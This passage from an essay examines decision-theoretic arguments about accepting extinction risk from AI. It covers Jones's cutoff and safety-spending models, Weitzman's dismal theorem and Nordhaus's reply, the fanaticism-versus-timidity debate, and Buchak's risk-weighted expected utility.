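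The ceiling applies to the utility of a single year, so it doesn't limit the benefit of having more years. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", because a person can die of cancer or of AI and cares only about the total risk. *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden's 2024 forum post extending the paper, shows where a figure of about 25% comes from. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing that stream exactly cancels the gain. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery depends on a similar trade-off.

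Jones also tries discounting the future less. This makes a planner more cautious if AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives. The cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3, because there is more future to lose and ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

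If AI also halves mortality, less discounting has the opposite effect and raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91% when γ is 2. With less discounting, the effective discount rate is 0.55% at ordinary mortality and 0.05% at the lower mortality, so a stream of welfare worth 1 a year has a total value of about 182 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. A 10% chance of the 2,000 is worth 200, which is more than 182, so the planner would accept a 90% chance of extinction.

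Part of this comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He replies with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. So a high cutoff doesn't require endless population growth, but 50% is far below 91%. The planner also still counts twice as many people as twice as good.

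*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), by the blogger harsimony, varies this last assumption. AI might raise birth rates as well as lower mortality, especially if digital minds count as people. If population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff in this version is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's original. Fast enough growth would justify almost any risk, and a society that repeatedly took such gambles would end in ruin. If utility also flattens as population grows, the cutoff drops to 36% with a logarithmic curve and to 8% with one that flattens faster.

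Jones also acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is 10% either way. Many people think extinction is much worse and would want lower cutoffs. The 25–30% cutoffs depend on rejecting that view and on AI doubling human lifespans.

### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

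The switch-off model assumes that growth stops when the AI does. Houlden instead lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI, which gives people less reason to gamble because they can expect to get richer anyway. With γ close to 1, 10% growth with AI and a 1% annual risk, the planner should run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. If γ is 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs it at all.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety research. He assumes that AI brings 30% growth at a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that the pause cuts that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it delays the growth. It helps only when γ is low and either the planner discounts little or the risk falls by the full tenth, and then it raises total welfare by up to 3.27%. A high γ makes a planner more cautious about extinction, yet the pause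 helps such a planner less, because they would run the AI only briefly and so gain less from making each year of it safer.

The size of the safety gain is an assumption here, and Houlden warns that a pause without investment in safety would achieve little. He also found an error in his code for calculating the best pause length. The corrected code gives a pause of some length in cases where the original gave none.

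### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

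Willingness to pay isn't enough, because the money also has to work. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure. Multiplying that by a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 times annual consumption gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of its income. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones gets the same answer with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk. He closes by asking how much people spend now and what evidence there is that it works.

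His full model uses a γ of 2 and a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

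Jones then runs the model ten million times, with risks anywhere from 0 to 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how effective spending is. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it is usually zero. In the main case, optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. So the case for spending depends on knowing that the risk is not tiny and that money can reduce it, and there is little evidence about either.

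This result and the low cutoffs both come from the high value of life. People close to the ceiling on consumption lose little by consuming less and gain a lot by staying alive.

### The dismal theorem

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling but no floor. If γ is 2, the variable part of utility is −1/c, which is −1 at today's consumption, −10 at a tenth of it and −1,000 at a thousandth. This doesn't affect Jones's analysis, because his only disaster is extinction, which he sets at 0. But *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, shows what can happen when losses have no floor. Weitzman suggested that two centuries of weak climate policy might bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and his argument depends on that uncertainty.

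Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's width, extreme outcomes are so rare that they barely affect the average. In practice, people have to estimate the width from limited observations, few or none of them catastrophes. They therefore average over many possible widths, some of them very large, which gives the combined distribution a heavy tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but never as thin as that of a bell curve whose width is known.

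Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem," the expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then infinite, because worse disasters are less likely, but not by enough to offset the greater harm they do. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything now to protect the future.

If γ is 2, for instance, each halving of consumption doubles the loss. Suppose the chance of at least *h* halvings is proportional to 1/*h*¹⁰. Going from 10 halvings to 11 cuts the chance by 61%, which more than offsets the doubled loss. Going from 20 to 21 cuts it by only 39%, so from there on each step adds more to the expected loss than the one before, without end. With better evidence, the power would be larger than 10, but that would only move the turning point further out.

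Twenty halvings leave about a millionth of today's consumption, and nobody could live on that. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, D, below which people die. He derives it from λ, the rate at which a society would trade extra consumption against the risk of its own destruction:

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

With γ at 2 and λ at 100, roughly the value for an individual life, D is 1% of today's consumption. If λ should be 1,000 for civilization as a whole, D is 0.1%. The expected value is now finite, but it grows without limit as λ rises. Weitzman argues that removing the infinity therefore makes the answer depend on λ, which nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later told his critics that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the theorem's details.

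### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, thinks that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that utility has no floor. Without a floor, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

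The tail also has to be heavy enough to make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman's model has a heavy tail in the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus instead puts the heavy tail in consumption itself, so each time the consumption level is halved, the probability of falling below it is divided by the same factor. For example, if the chance of falling below a small fraction *x* of today's consumption is proportional to *x*³, the expected loss is infinite only if γ is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

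He based the power of 3 on output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods, and the power for all these declines was about 4.2. For declines of more than 70% it was about 2.4, which would lower the threshold for γ to 3.4. The observations at the far end of his graph all come from Liberia. The tail thus seems to get heavier where the data are sparsest, and the collapse of one country while its neighbours still function is weak evidence about a global collapse.

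Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite expected loss. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument, writing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage the highest possible temperatures would do.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem contains no policies to choose between. A decision maker needs to know how much each policy changes the chance of disaster. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, their size has no bearing on what to do. An infinite loss also makes policies impossible to compare by expected value. In the running example, if L were infinite, fast and slow development would both have an expected value of minus infinity, even though fast development makes the worst outcome twice as likely.

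Corey Dethier seems right to argue that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a decision. Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun" in climate data, but he still wants analysts to watch for such cases. His list of candidates includes "robotic enslavement".

### A ceiling on K

Let the ordinary outcome in the running example, worth 10, be Jones's world of 2% growth, and let the worst outcome be extinction, so L is 0. Fast development is then better only if K is above 20, meaning that the best outcome has to be more than twice as good as the ordinary one. With γ at 2, Jones's formulas give:

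| Best outcome | K | Fast minus slow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 10.5 | −0.47 |
| Infinite consumption | 10.8 | −0.46 |
| Infinite consumption, half the mortality | 14.4 | −0.28 |
| The same, with less discounting | 113.5 | +4.7 |

No amount of wealth raises K to 20. Longer lives can, but only if the decision maker discounts the future very little. With log utility, wealth alone could be enough. If the ordinary outcome kept consumption at today's level, K would reach 20 once people consumed about 400 times as much. Any outcome worse than extinction would make L positive and increase the value K must reach. Without a floor on utility, L could be arbitrarily large.

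This ceiling limits how much one person can get out of a year's consumption, but not how many people there are or how long they live. The futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, with billions of settled galaxies, could therefore have an enormous K even if γ were 3. Capping that K would require a ceiling on total value, which philosophers dispute on other grounds.

Estimates of γ also differ enough to change the decision. Weitzman considers 2 plausible, while harsimony puts measured values at about 1.5. At 1.5, Jones's formulas give cutoffs for acceptable risk of 10.3% for 10% growth and 16.7% for infinite consumption, more than double those at 2. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If AI brought 10% growth but no longer lives, either risk would be low enough to go ahead with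 γ at 1.5 but too high with γ at 2.

Better measurement could narrow that range but could not show that utility has a ceiling. Suppose utility follows 7 − 1/c up to the consumption of the richest person alive, then rises with the logarithm of consumption. No choice anyone has made would distinguish this curve from Jones's. The two would give nearly the same cutoff for 10% growth, but for infinite consumption Jones's curve gives 7.1% and the other gives 100%.

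Houlden passes on a suggestion by the economist Philip Trammell that the ceiling, ū, should rise over time, because new products make possible a better life than any amount of money could buy before. For example, even infinite wealth could not have bought an antibiotic a thousand years ago. If AI invents things of comparable importance, a ceiling based on what people can buy today would be too low, and K would be larger than in the table.

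## Should tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes drive the decision?

If K has no upper limit, a good enough best outcome can make up for being extremely unlikely, however small its probability, and the same is true of a bad enough worst outcome if L has no limit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a case in which accepting this and rejecting it both seem wrong.

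A dying woman learns from God that there is no afterlife, but he gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 happy years, which works with a probability of 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², about 0.998, and she accepts again. Every trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

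Suppose a woman is guaranteed one more year of life and is offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99. Refusing any one of them would seem timid, but if she accepts them all, she gives up the guaranteed year for almost certain death.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties:

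- **Recklessness:** for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure thing.
- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability, no matter how strictly one defines "slight".
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

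The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. Say that a fall of 0.1% counts as slight.
2. Take any sure payoff and any target probability, such as one in a trillion. About 27,600 falls of 0.1% lead from certainty to the target.
3. At each fall, raise the payoff enough to make the new ticket better than the last. Step 1 guarantees that some payoff will do.
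4. If the theory is transitive, the final ticket is better than the sure payoff. The payoff and the target could have been anything, so the theory is reckless.

A well-known objection to giving up transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up poorer with what they had at the start. Most of the debate is therefore about recklessness and timidity. Someone who maximizes expected value is timid if value has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't. Total utilitarians, for example, are reckless about creating happy lives.

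The same argument applies to tickets that bring years of suffering. A negatively reckless person would rather suffer many years for certain than face a minute chance of a sufficiently longer term. A negatively timid person sometimes refuses a deal that would greatly shorten the suffering because it makes the suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity. An expected value maximizer is negatively timid only if there is a floor on how bad things can be, but further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that there is a ceiling on the value of extra happy years, though less strongly. MacAskill and Assadi's infernotopia suggests the same contrast between bad and good outcomes.

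### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends fanaticism, which is nearly the same property as recklessness. Its main example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run infinitely many blissful minds, and the donation has a tiny chance of bringing this about.

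Expected value favours the research over the bednets, even if the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success and the bednets would save a billion people. The same holds if the number of minds at stake is finite but large enough.

Most people find that absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a reason to distrust the intuition, but not to adopt the opposite view, because a donor can understand exactly how small 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is and still choose the bednets.

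He also argues that moderates, who reject fanaticism, face a dilemma about scale. Suppose a moderate prefers some certain benefit to a one-in-a-trillion chance of any benefit, however large. If that preference would not hold for a much smaller certain benefit, then multiplying every payoff by the same number can change the moderate's ranking, even though the units of value are arbitrary. If it would hold however small the certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where no benefit at the lower one, however vast, is better than an imperceptible benefit at the higher one.

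### Ancient Egypt and ancient India

The Egyptology objection began in population ethics, as an argument against judging the world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that moderates can have the same problem.

With a ceiling on utility, a planner's best choice can depend on past value that they cannot change. Suppose total value *x* has a utility of *x*/(1 + *x*), the curve used earlier for futures. A planner can add 1 unit for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 4. If the rest of history is worth 0, the sure unit gives an expected utility of 0.50 and the gamble gives 0.40, so the planner should take the sure unit. If ancient Egypt was worth 10, the sure unit gives 0.917 and the gamble gives 0.921, so the planner should gamble.

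Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme case. Suppose there is some chance that *n* people live in another galaxy, whatever anyone here does. The first option has a tiny probability of creating *n* people here, but only if the other galaxy is empty. The second option has a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many people, but only if the other galaxy is inhabited. The second seems far better. Yet choosing it slightly lowers the chance that at least *n* people exist somewhere, and a timid theory sometimes implies that no number of extra people can make up for that.

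A moderate could instead insist that unaffected events never change a ranking. Wilkinson answers with what he calls the Indology Objection, which is about learning more. Suppose the moderate prefers a sure gain of 1 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2,000. (A real case would have a much smaller probability, but the arithmetic is the same.) Nobody knows how well life went in ancient India. The total value of life there could lie anywhere in a range of billions of units, with about a one-in-a-billion chance of falling in any particular unit.

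Whatever target we set for the total value of the world, the sure gain makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short by less than 1, which has a chance of about one in a billion. The long shot makes the difference if it pays off and the rest falls short by less than 2,000, which has a chance of 1/1,000 × 2,000/1,000,000,000, or two in a billion. If probabilities fall slowly enough toward the extremes of the range, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every possible target. Decision theorists then say that it stochastically dominates the sure gain, and nearly all of them would choose it.

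So the moderate should choose the long shot. But if a scholar told them exactly what happened in ancient India, they would choose the sure gain, whatever the answer was. They know this in advance and still have to choose the long shot.

### Replies from the moderates

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, whom Tarsney credits with strong arguments on both sides, has used the principle about learning more to argue against fanatics. In one game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2ⁿ units of value if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible value of *n* adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a fanatic who maximizes expected value prefers the unplayed game to any prize it could yield.

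Suppose there are two such games, one with a blue coin and one with a green coin. Once the fanatic learns what the blue game pays, they would rather have the green game, whatever the amount. If people should choose now as they know they would after learning more, the fanatic should already prefer green to blue and, by the same reasoning, blue to green.

Fanatics could restrict the principle to gambles with a limited range of prizes. But that restriction would also protect moderates from the argument from ancient India, which needs a range with no lower limit. With a lower limit, the sure gain would raise the worst possible total and the long shot would not, so the long shot could not be better at every target. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptology argument against Russell, and it seems to be the stronger of the two arguments.

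Barrett makes a broader version of this reply in *In Defence of Moderation*, arguing that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, while others raise problems that fanatics also have. Barrett compares theories of choice to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects and speeds but fails at the extremes. On this view, a rule can be a good guide to decisions about malaria and bednets even if it doesn't settle what to do about probabilities of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

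Fanatics also seem easy to exploit. In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for the victim's wallet and promises a magical reward tomorrow. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but whatever tiny probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. One answer is that bigger promises are less believable. If every tenfold increase in the reward makes the promise at least ten times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. This answer doesn't work for the devil's tickets, because their odds are stated.

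### What a ceiling or a cutoff costs

Moderates usually limit either how much an outcome can count or how small a probability can be and still count.

Bounded utility puts a ceiling on how much an outcome can be worth, as CRRA curves with γ above 1 do for each year of a life. The ceiling makes the woman stop trading once her ticket is good enough, but it also makes people extremely cautious near the top. Someone certain of a future at 99.9% of the ceiling should refuse even a 0.2% risk of losing everything, whatever the prize. Bounded utility can also make today's decisions depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because past welfare affects how close the total is to the ceiling. Treating risk aversion as separate from utility doesn't remove the need for a ceiling, since Beckstead and Thomas show that risk-weighted utility is still reckless without one.

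In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities. A simple version of this rule drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. But any outcome can be divided into more specific, less likely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of many tiny chances of slightly different happy decades, and dropping them all leaves nothing to evaluate.

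Tail discounting avoids that problem because its result doesn't depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, say 0.01%, except to break ties.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timid theories in general, whichever of these methods the theories use. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An upgrade would let it save 10,000, but in 1% of the cases in which it runs, it would malfunction and save only 999. The upgrade seems well worth having. A second upgrade raises the usual figure to 100,000 and lowers the malfunction figure to 998. After 1,000 such upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody when it malfunctions. Each upgrade multiplied the usual benefit by ten and sacrificed at most one life, in an unlikely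 case. Yet a theory that is timid at these numbers implies that the final machine is no better than the original.

### A tiny probability or a tiny difference?

The long shots discussed so far mostly offer a tiny chance of something enormous and otherwise little or nothing. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices seldom look like this. A voter's candidate already has a middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Similarly, even without one person's work to prevent extinction, the probabilities of survival and extinction may both be substantial. The work shifts a very small amount of probability from extinction to survival.

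Tarsney illustrates the difference with two choices, in which ε is a very small number. In the first, the probability itself is tiny:

| | State 1 (probability 1 − 2ε) | State 2 (probability 2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1/ε |

In the second, both states have a probability of about a half:

| | State 1 (probability 0.5 − ε) | State 2 (probability 0.5 + ε) |
|---|---|---|
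| Sure gain | 1 + 1/ε | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1/ε |

Let ε be one in a million, so that the jackpot, 1/ε, is worth a million. In the first choice, the sure gain has an expected value of 1 and the long shot has an expected value of 2. In the second, someone who does nothing gets the jackpot in state 1 and nothing in state 2. They can add 1 unit to both states, which gives an expected value of 500,000, or move the jackpot to state 2, which is more probable by two in a million and gives 500,001. In both choices, the long shot gives up a sure unit for an added two-in-a-million chance of a million, and its expected value is higher by exactly 1. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds expected value fanatical in the first choice will find it fanatical in the second.

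Tail discounting treats the two choices differently because it ignores tiny probabilities but not tiny differences between large ones. In the first choice, the jackpot's probability is 0.0002%. With a cutoff of 0.01%, the rule ignores the jackpot, so the sure gain is better. In the second, the jackpot has a probability of about 50% under both options. Trimming 0.01% from each end removes almost nothing, so the long shot is still better.

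Bounded utility is less predictable. With the curve *x*/(1 + *x*), the sure gain is better in both of these choices, with an expected utility of 0.50 against almost nothing in the first and 0.75 against 0.50 in the second. But suppose the jackpot is already nearly certain, with only a three-in-a-million chance of getting nothing. Adding 1 unit to every outcome hardly helps someone who has a million, because their utility is close to its maximum of 1. Nearly all the benefit comes in the case where they would have got nothing, which rises in utility from 0 to 0.5, for an expected gain of 1.5 millionths. Cutting the chance of that case from three in a million to one in a million gains 2 millionths, so a person with bounded utility now takes the long shot.

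The shift could be much smaller, as long as the bad case is correspondingly rare and the good one is close enough to the ceiling. The ceiling can therefore lead a person who thinks humanity will probably flourish to prefer a minute reduction in extinction risk to a certain benefit.

### Why no rule refuses every long shot

Tarsney proves that a stricter rule would rank some options in a cycle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first. Under this rule, some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever the outcomes and however likely they were to begin with.

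The proof needs as many equally likely states as it takes to make each shift small enough, perhaps a million. Three are enough to show the pattern:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deal 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Deal 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Deal 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new deal adds 1 in every state and subtracts 4 in one of them. With a million states, each deal would make a large loss only one in a million more likely, so the rule would favour every swap. But the last deal is worse than the first in every state, so anyone who follows the rule prefers each deal to the one before and also prefers the first to the last. The proof assumes only that preferences should not be circular, that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and that any outcome could be better.

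Tarsney describes a rule of this strict kind, quantile discounting, which compares two options percentile by percentile and disregards any advantage confined to a narrow enough band of percentiles. It always ranks a sure improvement above a small enough cut in extinction risk, but its rankings can be cyclic, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. An alternative is to treat all outcomes above some level, such as the value of a trillion long, happy lives, as equally good. This avoids the cycles, but saving one more life above that level adds no value.

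Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should be permissivists. On this view, rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor their opposite, and people may have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure gains. Someone offered the deals in the table might begin with only one firm preference, for deal 0 over deal 3. They may take deal 1 and then deal 2, treating each choice as a commitment. They then have to refuse deal 3, because it would leave them with 3 when they could have kept 4. This lets them act like a moderate for a long time without ever completing the circle. But permissivism gives little guidance about which long shots to refuse, and Tarsney admits that the only reason he has offered for preferring it to fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive.

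Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that people are less free to refuse long shots in practice than in theory, because any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value. This follows from the same uncertainty that caused trouble over ancient India. People who care about all welfare everywhere are unsure by billions of lives how much value there is outside their control. Suppose the spread is a billion lives and a sure option would save 100. The sure option then raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most about one in ten million. An astronomically large prize would reach almost any total, so a long shot with a clearly higher chance than that of winning it can beat the sure option for every total. People remain free to refuse long shots below roughly that probability. The result depends on adding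 up value across the whole universe, which many people would reject, and on the uncertainty having heavy enough tails.

### Who faces the problem in AI?

In the running example, the pace of development changes the chance of each extreme by five percentage points, and a 0.01% cutoff would exclude none of the outcomes. A government or leading laboratory with that much influence doesn't have to decide whether fanaticism is true, though it can still dispute K and L. Christiano's figure of about 10% for a takeover within a year is also far too large to raise the problem of tiny probabilities.

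A single researcher or donor might lower the chance of human extinction by only one in a million, say from 10% to 9.9999%. With about eight billion people alive, that would save about 8,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations. Expected value therefore favours the work over a project certain to save 100 people. Tail discounting gives the same answer, because the difference between the two extinction probabilities is tiny but neither probability is close to 0 or 1.

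Refusing such work on principle can also do harm when many people do it. If a million people could each remove a millionth of the risk, but each decided that their share was too small to matter, the whole risk would remain. Tarsney notes that someone who repeatedly ignores small risks of catastrophe may also make one almost inevitable. An AI company can make the same mistake if it ships hundreds of updates and ignores the negligible risk in each.

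In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to identify a view that undermines the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success. According to a forum *Summary* of her paper on tiny probabilities, Petra Kosonen likewise argues that ignoring very small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without defeating the case for working on the far future.

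The researcher's one-in-a-million effect is far larger than the smallest shifts in probability that expected value can justify pursuing. Bostrom has estimated that a civilization spread among the stars could support at least 10⁵² lives in digital form. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, raising the probability of such a future by one in 10³⁰ adds 10²⁰ lives in expectation. Nobody can estimate a shift that small, or even tell whether a particular action would raise or lower the odds. A researcher who can point to a plausible one-in-a-million effect has a reason to act that doesn't depend on this calculation.

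### Remote utopias inside K

A tiny probability can still drive a government's decision through K, because K is an average over many possible good outcomes. Suppose K is 15 and the worst outcome is extinction, so L is 0. Slow development is then better by 0.25. If there is also a one-in-a-billion chance that the best outcome is a utopia worth 10¹², K rises to about 1,015, and fast development is better by almost 50.

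Yet the utopia has a probability of only one in ten billion under fast development and half that under slow development. Nearly all of the case for speed comes from this tiny chance, so removing it through tail discounting restores the preference for going slowly. Anyone who argues for speed because K is very high should therefore say how much of K would remain if the most remote outcomes were left out.

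It is easy to give a remote outcome too much probability. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticizes what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, the argument that a claim need not be likely to matter because "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough. One such claim is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The post objects that defenders give such claims a probability of 1% or so without much new evidence. The objection is stronger when the stakes are enormous, because the decision can then depend on a choice between two tiny probabilities that few people could explain. If the utopia's chance in the example were one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, K would be 16, and slow development would be better again.

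### When neither tail has a limit

Fanaticism can support either speed or caution. A large enough utopia can justify speed however unlikely it is, and a bad enough hell can rule speed out even if it is just as unlikely. In the last example, suppose the worst outcome also has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a world of suffering as bad as 10¹³ units. L then rises from 0 to 10,000, which makes slow development better by about 450. A large enough utopia would reverse the result again. If neither tail has a limit, both expected values can become infinite and, as with Weitzman's infinite loss, impossible to compare.

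Someone might think there is a limit to how good an outcome can be but no limit to how bad. For them, a remote chance of vast suffering can outweigh every good outcome, even utopia. This view favours slow development only if going slowly makes the suffering less likely. If delay made it even slightly more likely, perhaps by handing control to a cruel regime, the same reasoning would favour speed.

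## What if the decision maker is averse to risk or distrusts the probabilities?

A ceiling on utility makes people cautious because each extra unit of welfare counts for less, but people can also be cautious when every unit counts the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from each new species. At one nature reserve she would certainly see 49. At another she would see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has a higher expected value (50 species rather than 49), yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

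The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for such choices. In this theory, as Buchak (2017) explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a person's attitude to risk counts alongside their utilities and probabilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one. With three outcomes, from worst to best, the value of an option is:

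u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

Here p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, and p₃ is the probability of reaching u₃. The risk function, r, turns each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a benefit gets a weight of 25%, so the second reserve is worth 25 to Sheila, while the first is still worth 49.

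Suppose the worst outcome in the running example is extinction, so L is 0. With r(p) = p², the two paces score:

- Fast: 0.9² × 10 + 0.1² × (K − 10) = 8 + 0.01K
- Slow: 0.95² × 10 + 0.05² × (K − 10) = 9 + 0.0025K

Under the risk-weighted rule, fast development wins only if K is above about 133, compared with 20 under expected value. At a K of 100, fast development scores higher on expected value, by 18 to 14, but slow development scores higher under the risk-weighted rule, by 9.25 to 9.0.

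Fast development adds five percentage points to the probability of each extreme. Under the risk-weighted rule, the five points at the top count as 0.75 and the five at the bottom count as 9.25. Outcomes worse than extinction therefore matter a great deal. Each unit of L adds about 12 to the K required to favor fast development, compared with 1 under expected value. A large enough K still favors fast development, but if L is 100, K has to exceed about 1,370.

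Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. This makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. For a risk function of the form pⁿ, n is then about 2.6, and fast development needs a K of roughly 540.

### Is this kind of caution rational?

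The best-known evidence for the theory is the Allais paradox. Mogensen describes it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer B to A and C to D. No utility function for money can produce both preferences, because A and B differ in the same way as C and D. Risk weighting can produce both if, for example, $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million and r(p) = p². B then scores 1 and A scores 0.99, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.012.

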